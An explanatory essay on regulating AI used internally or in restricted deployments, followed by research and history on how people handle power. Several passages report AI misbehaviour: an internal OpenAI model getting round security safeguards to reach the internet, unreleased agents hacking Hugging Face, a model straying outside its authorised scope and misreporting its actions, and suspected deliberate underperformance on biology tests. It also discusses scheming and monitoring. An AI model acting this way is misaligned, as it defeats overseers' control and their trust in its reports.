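# Should powerful AI be deployed without regulation beyond public chatbots and image generators?

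## What counts as deploying AI beyond public chatbots and image generators?

Anyone with an internet connection can use ChatGPT or Claude, the chatbots of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also uses the same technology internally for research and engineering. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by running code and using other software) were doing this work at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Part of their work is building Claude's successors. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

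Mint does not report whether those agents ran a model that the public can also use, but some of Anthropic's work relies on models that the public cannot use. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major encryption standards. Outsiders learn of such work when the company chooses to tell them. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes to publish regular figures because the world cannot currently see into AI companies.

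### Four kinds of deployment

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, so a model at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. A chess program that can beat every human alive is not a frontier model, because it can only play chess.

People use an AI model as part of a system that also includes the instructions, databases and safeguards around it, so the same model can be in service in guarded and unguarded forms at the same time. Developers of image generators, for example, usually filter what users type, watermark the results and train the model to refuse certain requests. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a "helpful-only" version without those measures, which the public does not get, will produce a photorealistic picture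 of almost any scene.

Deploying a system means making it available for use. Public deployment means offering a model to anyone who signs up, either as an app such as ChatGPT or through a paid programming interface that other firms use to build it into their products. Releasing an open-weight model goes further, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back.

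In a restricted deployment, a company offers a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations, such as government testers. The United States has pushed developers to submit models for testing a month before release, and Britain runs tests through its AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. A company might also give a bank a model without the usual refusals about hacking, so that the bank's engineers can look for security flaws in its own software.

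Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, as with Anthropic's agents. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how it may differ from external deployment. The system may have different safeguards and wider permissions, a small number of people have privileged access to it, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, above all automating AI research. The researchers found no public evidence of how much scrutiny companies apply when they use such systems internally.

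Using a powerful AI model only inside the company that built it can count as deployment, because the model can do harm before it is released. METR argued in January 2025 that this sets such models apart from most products. Outsiders can steal the model, employees can misuse it in secret, and agents running inside the company could sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere. Theft remains possible even after the company stops using the model, as long as the trained parameters are on its computers. When METR made this argument, it was mostly about what might happen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, notes that unreleased models have since been responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Her unnamed sources also describe the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones.

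The last group of users is governments and armed forces. The British government's latest budget put another £500 million behind a package that includes AI-powered cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). An army might use a model to sort through drone footage or to plan an attack. To the seller, this will often look like restricted deployment to one more customer. It belongs in a separate category because a state may lawfully use force, can keep its use of AI secret, and writes the rules that everyone else must follow. Stix and colleagues also mention that AI companies could merge with government projects, and expect many of their concerns about internal deployment to still apply after a merger.

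### What "unregulated" means

Here, a deployment is unregulated if no binding rule written for the risk in question applies to it. Ordinary liability law can still apply, so a company whose model injures someone may have to pay damages if it failed to take reasonable care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep that liability but denies that it can ensure safety on its own, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the commentator thezvi. One reason to agree with him is that damages come only after the harm, and only if a court still exists to award them and the company can pay.

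The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 to police themselves. Anthropic has since added a trial rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Such promises can change what a company does, but nobody can enforce them, and a company that keeps them may fall behind one that made none. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the same article.

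The lightest binding rules are duties to disclose. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services rather than AI specifically, would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The value of disclosure depends on the quality of the documents companies file. thezvi accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's frontier AI law, while treating a separate one as its real framework.

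Mandatory testing goes further, since an outsider checks the developer's claims. The developer still makes the decision, though, unless somebody can act on a bad result. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed something close to this, an American-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Whether that amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a model that fails the screening.

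The most restrictive option is a legal ban on training stronger models. According to Mills, this would require every company to do what some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already want their employers to do voluntarily. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

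A model can be at several of these steps at once. A law might require months of testing before a public release but not cover the year in which the developer used the model in-house. Rules for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, by contrast, apply in the laboratory, long before anyone sells a product. Whether an AI law covers in-house use may depend largely on how "deploy" is interpreted. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases the word could cover more than a public or commercial release. Their finding does not mean that the broader reading is being enforced.

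### Power and its stewardship

Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including against the wishes of others. It can come from money, votes, weapons, expertise or a large workforce that follows instructions. A company that can run 30,000 AI agents has something like extra staff whom it doesn't need to recruit or persuade.

Stewardship of power is how responsibly those who hold power use it, restrain it and answer for it, which takes more than good intentions. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who thinks Amodei is sincere can still find the question fair, because accountability requires someone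 else who can demand answers.

Concentration of power means that a few people or bodies can decide for many others, who cannot refuse, correct or replace them. An elected government decides for millions, but it does not fit this definition as long as courts can overrule it and voters can remove it. If a single company supplied the only AI model on which a country's hospitals, banks and ministries could run, it might have fewer formal powers than the government but be much harder to remove. Its power would be concentrated even if it behaved impeccably.

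AI companies do not dispute that AI could concentrate power in a few hands. OpenAI has committed to opposing the concentration of power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, writes in *Our principles* (2026) that a small group could end up holding power. The company's preferred remedy is competition, which it says in *People must remain in control of the future* helps prevent concentration. That prediction about the market could turn out false.

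### Misuse, loss of control and concentration

People who worry about powerful AI often worry about quite different things. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, lists loss of control separately from misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. That distinction is worth keeping, and concentration of power should be counted as a third, separate danger.

The most familiar case is misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), a cyberattack in November 2026 led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some of its services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that AI tools had enabled it. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this, and that the investigation was continuing. The person misusing a model may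 be a stranger, a thief who stole it, or an employee of the company that made it.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly put such a system in charge of AI research, the system could gather access and resources over a long period before anyone noticed.

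AI could also concentrate power even if nobody misuses it and it does exactly what it is asked. A company could keep its best model to itself and use it, within the law, to out-research its competitors, design better products and draft better arguments for legislators. After some years, its rivals might be gone and the government might be unable to function without the company, leaving a few people to decide for many. Altman raised a version of this worry in an August 2026 interview, warning that a handful of companies or people might control AI while nobody else had any say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). Concerns about misuse and loss of control are supported by past incidents, whereas this scenario rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

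The three risks are worth separating because reducing one can increase another. Keeping a model in-house makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but it leaves all of the model's power with the people inside, which may make the concentration of power worse. Mills describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models in-house, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Similarly, a model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to escape control, but it is also a more effective tool for whoever gives the instructions.

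### The argument and its timing

The argument under examination runs as follows:

1. People have often handled great power badly.
2. The strongest AI systems multiply the power of whoever controls them.
3. Where no binding rules apply, little besides the restraint of those people stands between that power and serious harm.
4. So it is dangerous to deploy such systems without regulation, including where the public never sees them.

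*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of three leading AI companies spoke in favour of limits within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Amodei asked for legislation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

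The American government has so far taken the opposite approach. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large firms would shape the rules to their own advantage, since they can absorb fixed compliance costs that small firms cannot. On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen could point to September's voluntary accord but to no new law.

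## How do the systems companies hold back differ from those the public can use?

AI companies still largely decide for themselves which models to hold back, from whom and for how long. Sometimes the held-back system is a stronger model than anything on sale. Often it is the same model the public can use, but it refuses fewer requests and has access to the company's own code and computers.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal with external deployment on six points: how a company configures the system, who can alter it, what work it does, how much regulators can see, where the system begins and ends, and who can hold the company to account. The comparison draws on earlier research and on public statements by AI companies and their executives. It contains no measurements from inside a company, so it is better evidence of how internal deployment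 can differ than of how often it does. OpenAI has since published a good deal about its own practice, and some of it does not match the paper's comparison.

### Stronger models and the wait before release

Staff have to test a new model before anyone can buy it, so a company's newest models are nearly always internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that the public waited months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. For example, an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months.

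In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from another model that it had not released. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so once checked, results like these are unusually good evidence of what a held-back system can do. They are poorer evidence of how far ahead of public systems it is, because readers cannot tell from a finished manuscript how many attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one took.

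Anthropic gave only selected outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times, and a later version completed it in six out of ten attempts.

Long attacks are a demanding test because one failure can end them. If the steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model would have to complete each one about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the number of completed attacks. The exact scores are weak evidence, though, because if nine successes fell at random across the twenty attempts, the later version would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. A simulation also doesn't show how the model would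 do against a real company's security team.

OpenAI's strongest evidence about its own models also comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, the scheme by which it rates how dangerous its models are. A model is Critical in this field if it meets either of two conditions:

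- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a single file. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and it notes that the V8 results describe the version for approved defenders, not the one ordinary customers get.

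Astra's release began two days later. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. Sweetman and Moneypenny announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Microsoft was also starting with a Limited Access Program.

Google was stricter at first with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) describes a very limited first group of testers working on cyber defence. They joined through Google's Fairwind programme. Google vetted each organisation, allowed only approved teams to use the model, and prohibited partners from reselling or sharing their access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Two weeks later Google opened Argon to developers and businesses worldwide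 and to Pro and Ultra subscribers (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). People on the free plan did not yet have access.

Those two weeks cover only the restricted stage. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon on the day of the announcement, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. The length of that earlier internal use matters more for an argument about internal deployment, and customers cannot observe it.

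OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but held it back in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in its place on 17 November. OpenAI did release two lighter 6.1 models, Sol and Terra, to the public.

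It is only partly clear what has happened to GPT-6.1 Astra since then. OpenAI can use its base for further training, which may produce later models, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Neither Origo nor Bloomberg reports that any customer or partner has had access to it, or says whether OpenAI's staff kept using it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cancelled model is still in use.

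### Looser refusals, heavier monitoring

Two customers can make the same request to the same model and get different answers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced hacking requests from the public, but let a small group of testers use it for that kind of work and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse.

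With GPT-6.2, the gap between what the model can do and what the public can use it for grew. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on flaws in Chrome and V8, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that, by its own admission, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security work that it allows. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's plan to offer fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests, under the name Daybreak Red, only to a smaller group with separate approval at launch.

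Safeguards are probably looser still inside a company. Kwon and Casper point out that the users are employees rather than strangers, and that researchers often find a "helpful-only" model more useful. An employee with the right permissions may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and could put it to harmful use deliberately or through carelessness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports only part of this. It describes encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring every internal run in which the model uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop the work. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before internal use, then went through a restricted period before staff more widely could use it as a coding agent. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 the company added Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them.

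OpenAI later introduced a version of this monitoring for the public's use of Astra, modelled on the internal one. Running it on all of Astra's tool use outside the company takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI says its safeguards must cover two dangers, and separating them resolves the apparent conflict. Refusals are meant to stop people from misusing the model, while monitoring and isolation are meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. A company can therefore relax refusals for staff it trusts and still monitor the model more closely than it does anywhere else. Held-back systems don't simply have fewer safeguards, at least at OpenAI, which tightened its internal controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Internal controls do much less to prevent deliberate misuse by the company's leaders, who also decide what the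 monitors look for.

### Code, computers and copies

Customers reach a model through an interface that limits, meters and logs what the model does. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. One system can then direct others with little human oversight. No single checkpoint would catch everything these systems might do together, because the directing system can alter the software it depends on.

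Google says a team of Argon agents found ways to save memory across its data centres and freed more than 300 tebibytes, according to Voice of Sikkim. Customers who rent Argon today get much the same model, but without access to Google's data centres.

A developer can also put many copies of a model to work on one project, where they share code and build on each other's results. Anthropic reports about 30,000 agents on its busiest internal platform. Millions of people use chatbots, but the copies they use work on unrelated tasks. The developer also pays less than an outside customer would. OpenAI charges $40 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that GPT-6.2 Astra writes. If 30,000 agents each wrote a million tokens a day, a customer would pay $1.2 million a day for the output alone, while the developer would pay only what it costs to run the machines.

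It is hard to say how much this speeds up the building of new models, because nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and development depends on the company's own ratings and its own definition of "leading". According to Digital Trends, Google says that with Argon its agents submitted over 35% more code changes, and engineers had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. These effects are large if the figures are right, but we still cannot tell from them how much sooner the next model will arrive, since progress need not rise in proportion to the number of code changes.

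The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret, because a model could write 90% of a program while a person still decides what the program is for and whether it works. AI Frontiers put the share at over 25% of new code at Google in 2025, and Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's figure of about 90% for Anthropic's internal code.

Insiders are no longer the only people who can use AI to help with AI research. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to contribute to better AI systems. The tests for this rating included working out why experiments at OpenAI had failed, writing programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip, and cutting the training time of a small language model. Anyone with a subscription can now ask Astra for this kind of help, but they can't give it OpenAI's unpublished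 experiments to learn from or a data centre to test its ideas in.

### What outsiders can see

When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its weak points. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment gets none of this scrutiny, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug.

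The lack of scrutiny also affects the models the public uses. When a company uses its best system to design the next one, it is deciding what the public will later get and when, and no outsider can examine those decisions.

Companies publish some of this information, but usually when they launch a product. OpenAI described its internal controls on Astra in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on the day the model came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on internal deployment. If a model never goes on sale, there is no launch to prompt such a report.

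Outsiders sometimes learn about internal models by accident. In July 2025, an American government employee mistakenly leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI, according to AI Frontiers.

Outside evaluators' results can differ considerably from a company's own. OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, with slightly worse results on the tests for its High threshold and slightly better ones on those for Critical, the threshold above it. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, but nobody has established this. OpenAI's scores alone would have given a reader little reason to suspect that the model had become much more dangerous in biology.

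### Is "public or not" the right line?

Held-back models often have only some of the features that would justify treating them as a separate class: greater ability, wider access and less scrutiny.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced the first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model was its unreleased flagship, which had been delayed because of that capability. By 27 October, eight weeks later, OpenAI was selling another model that met the threshold, GPT-6.1 Terra, to every Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscriber, and to developers at $1 per million input tokens. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own example of a job for Terra is copying invoice details into accounting software.

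Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra, so a subscriber cannot simply ask it to break into a bank. But a model keeps the abilities it refuses to use, and people keep finding ways around refusals. In early tests GPT-6.2 resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra had, and Infobae reports that OpenAI adjusted the limits in response. Open-weight models are harder to control because a user can train the refusals away on a private computer, where no company is monitoring the work or can close the account. If AI tools did enable November's attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, as Burnham believes, the attackers may not have needed one that was withheld from the public.

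Holding a model back can also do some good. AI Frontiers calls the period before release an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms can use the new model to repair flaws before attackers can use it too. Google gave this as a reason for Argon's restricted start. Some evidence suggests that it can work. The security firm Irregular used GPT-6.2 Astra to find unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae reports that the process of notifying the makers has begun, and that no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. How much a buffer helps depends on who gets access during it and how long it lasts, and two weeks is short for a hospital that has to test each repair before installing it.

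A system's capability and the access people have to it are therefore a better basis for policy than whether it is public. A weak model that sorts holiday requests inside an AI company is internal and harmless. A Critical model supplied to fifty outside firms without its usual refusals is neither public nor internal, and a rule written around public release could miss it. Astra shows why access matters as well as capability, since the same underlying model may refuse a subscriber's request, help an approved tester attack a browser, and work on its own successor for an employee. OpenAI's own rules partly reflect this. According to Help Net Security, they require safeguards during development once a model is Critical, whatever the company's plans for release.

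The main objection to a rule based on capability is that capability is hard to measure. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but measuring what it can do takes experts, time and the developer's cooperation. The outside testers of GPT-6.2 had all three and still disagreed about its abilities in biology, and the newer Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Developers also do most of the measuring, so the rule could end up depending on the companies it is meant to restrain.

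That is a good reason to have outsiders do more of the testing, and to use whether a model is public only to decide how much its developer should have to report. Developers should have to disclose more about a model when the public can see less of it through ordinary use. The safeguards should depend on what the model can do and what it can access. They would then have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra from the first day an employee could run it, and would still apply now if anyone at OpenAI is using it.

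## How well have people handled great power?

The case against deploying powerful AI without regulation starts from the claim that people have often handled great power badly. Lord Acton, a Victorian historian and politician, gave the best-known statement of this claim on 5 April 1887, in the letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

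Acton was arguing about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and historian, had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, and thought historians should be slow to condemn people in authority. Acton, a Catholic, pointed out that these popes had built the Inquisition. He wanted historians to presume the worst of powerful people, and to presume it more strongly the more power they had, because the law seldom holds rulers to account and historians have to make up for that. His evidence was a list of rulers who had done terrible things, but the list can't show that power made them do it, because it leaves out similar people who never held power.

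A list like Acton's has at least three possible explanations. Power may make people worse. People who are already ruthless may want power more than others and be better at getting it. Or power may free people to do what they were always inclined to do. Acton seems to have believed more than one of these, since he also wrote that great men are almost always bad men and that authority makes them worse.

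The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If ruthless people seek power, choosing leaders more carefully would solve much of the problem. If power changes whoever holds it, even a well-chosen leader needs limits. If power reveals character, a candidate's good behaviour in a junior job is poor evidence of how he will behave at the top.

### Testing the effect of power

Real careers mix all three explanations, so psychologists give power to people at random and watch what they do. David Kipnis ran an early experiment of this kind in 1972, described in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013). Twenty-eight business students managed workers remotely in a simulated company. Half could raise pay, cut pay or transfer workers, while the others could only persuade. The managers with these powers relied on persuasion in 16% of their 198 attempts to influence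 a worker.

Kipnis found that managers with power over pay rated their workers lower than managers who had to rely on persuasion did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower the rating. Only 35% of the managers with power over pay wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the others. But each group had only 14 managers, so that is five people against eleven, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. MacLellan asked journal editors and other experts and could find no published replication in four decades. His own attempt had seven participants, too few to settle anything.

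Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, proposed a general theory of why power affects behaviour. Powerful people enjoy more rewards and freedom, so they feel better, notice opportunities, think more automatically and act with fewer inhibitions. People with little power face more threats and punishments, so they hold back. A person with fewer inhibitions might be quicker to bully a colleague but also quicker to help a stranger, so the theory does not imply that powerful people behave badly.

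*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier work, that supports this theory. It covers more than 400 studies and nearly 270,000 participants, and suggests that power changes behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thinking. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 154 articles and found that feeling powerful explained behaviour better than holding power did. Holding power also had a direct effect in the opposite direction, making people more inhibited. Perhaps this is because people in real positions of power have duties and are watched by others, while people who only imagine having power are not.

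People can act boldly without abusing their power. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled experiments on whether a temporary sense of power makes people less helpful. In one of its models, based on 105 results, the estimated effect was a very slight drop in helpfulness (0.09 of a standard deviation), and the margin of error included no effect.

### Leaders who divide money

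The strongest experiments on abuse itself come from Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They gave people real control over other people's money. In the first experiment they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders at random. A leader with one follower began with 220 points to the follower's 190, and could choose between three options:

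- leave things as they were;
- give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20;
- take 50 more points, which cost the follower 60.

Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gave the leader 150 points and cost the followers 180 in total. Everyone was anonymous, and the points were paid out in cash.

Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% probability of choosing a harmful one. Having either more followers or a fourth option raised that probability to about 60%, and having both raised it to 78%.

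The researchers explain this with a simple model. Suppose a leader takes an amount *x* from the group, and the group thinks that *n* is the most a leader may fairly take. The leader's satisfaction is then

*U* = *L* + *l* × *x* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the money the leader starts with, *l* is the leader's gain per unit taken, and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort of each unit beyond the fair amount. Up to *n* there is no discomfort, so the leader takes at least that much. Beyond *n*, the leader keeps taking only if the gain *l* exceeds the discomfort *c*(*p*). The theory is that discomfort falls as power *p* rises, so a powerful leader breaks a rule that a weaker one would keep.

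A second experiment tested this with a rule that the participants had set themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the harmful option. The game then ran for fifteen rounds in three stages, during which 72 of the 168 leaders gained power. Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option beforehand, 47% of those who stayed weak never used it in the later stages, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who had scored higher on a test of honesty began by taking less, but this did not protect them from the effect of added power. That effect was larger in leaders with high testosterone.

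These results are good evidence that power can change what ordinary people do, since chance decided who got it, but weaker evidence that it changes their character. When a leader with one follower took 50 points, that follower lost 60, but when a leader with three followers did so, each lost only 20. Leaders with more followers may have found this easier because no single person lost much. The fourth option also tripled the prize. In the second experiment, the probability that a newly powerful leader would choose a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with extra followers, and then to 39% once the bigger prize was available. Greater temptation could explain much of that increase without any change in character.

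For a ruler's subjects the distinction may not matter, because real power also brings larger prizes and spreads the cost over more people.

### Does good character help?

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) came to a more hopeful conclusion about character. The researchers measured moral identity, or how important it is to someone to be fair, caring and so on. Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less so. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, the study included 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. The undergraduates then shared a pool of 500 points, from which each could take up to ten. Taking more improved a student's own chance in a $100 lottery but left less in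 the common pool.

This finding fits the idea that power reveals character. In their review, *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) likewise find that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but does not always have bad results. The earlier finding is harder to reconcile with that of Bendahan and colleagues, whose honest leaders were not immune to corruption. The two teams measured different traits, and Bendahan's team gave people power, while the other asked many participants to recall having it.

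Some studies of power ask people to recall having it, which is a questionable substitute for actual power. Mead and colleagues (2018) note that recalling power raised people's self-esteem in one study, whereas actual power over a group task did not in others. Some findings from this line of research have also failed to replicate. In a 2006 experiment, people who had recalled being powerful were more likely to draw an "E" on their foreheads so that it read correctly from their own side, apparently overlooking how others would see it. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to replicate the study. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports mixed results from further attempts in person and online, with an overall estimate compatible with no effect.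 Lammers and colleagues suggest that the method works only on people who find such a memory easy to recall. That may be right, but then researchers could learn little about everyone else from it.

Experiments that assign power at random cannot test whether bad people seek it, and other evidence on this is thin. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* reports a German study that compared 76 people imprisoned for serious white-collar crime with 150 managers outside prison and found that the prisoners were more narcissistic. This suggests that character helps distinguish managers who commit crimes from those who don't, but not that narcissists are keener to become managers. University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* reports that power over others was associated with more aggression and exploitation, while a sense of control over one's own life was associated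 with less. These are associations, so the explanation may be that aggressive people are more likely to end up in charge.

These experiments are weak evidence about heads of state or chief executives. The leaders in the first Swiss experiment were students who earned about $16 for a quarter of an hour. They had not fought for their position, and no court, newspaper or rival could punish them for what they did with it. A president has far more to gain and many years to get used to power, but far more people are watching. We can reasonably conclude that ordinary people take more for themselves when they have more opportunity, but we need historical evidence to judge how strongly that applies to a president or a chief executive.

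### Four holders of great power

Historical cases have real stakes, but nobody assigned power at random or kept a control group. They are also a poor guide to how often people abuse power, since historians write more about a famine than about an official who did his job. They can still show what stopped an abuse and how long that took.

Of the four, the East India Company most resembles a modern company with the power of a state. Shareholders in London elected its directors, and it had its own army. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose side had just lost a war against it, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. This made it the ruler of tens of millions of people. When famine struck in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, its governor in Bengal, reported in 1772 that it had taken more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, although by his estimate at least a third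 of the inhabitants had died. Some later historians put the toll much lower.

Parliament intervened once the company needed a government loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 required the company to show ministers its political correspondence. It also created a governor-general, a council that could outvote him, and a new court in Calcutta. Hastings, the governor-general, and the council spent years fighting each other. In 1784 a second law gave a government Board of Control authority over the company's political and military decisions, and in 1858, after a great rebellion, the Crown took over. The first supervision came eight years after 1765, stronger supervision after nineteen years, and full state control after ninety-three. Under the Crown, Indians still could not vote out the people who governed them, and millions died in another famine between 1876 and 1878.

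A government controlled nuclear weapons from the start. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and killed more than 100,000 people. The day after the second attack, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. Within a year, Congress passed a law that put the atomic programme under a civilian commission. These measures quickly limited the military's power over the bomb, but they left the final decision with one person. An American president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

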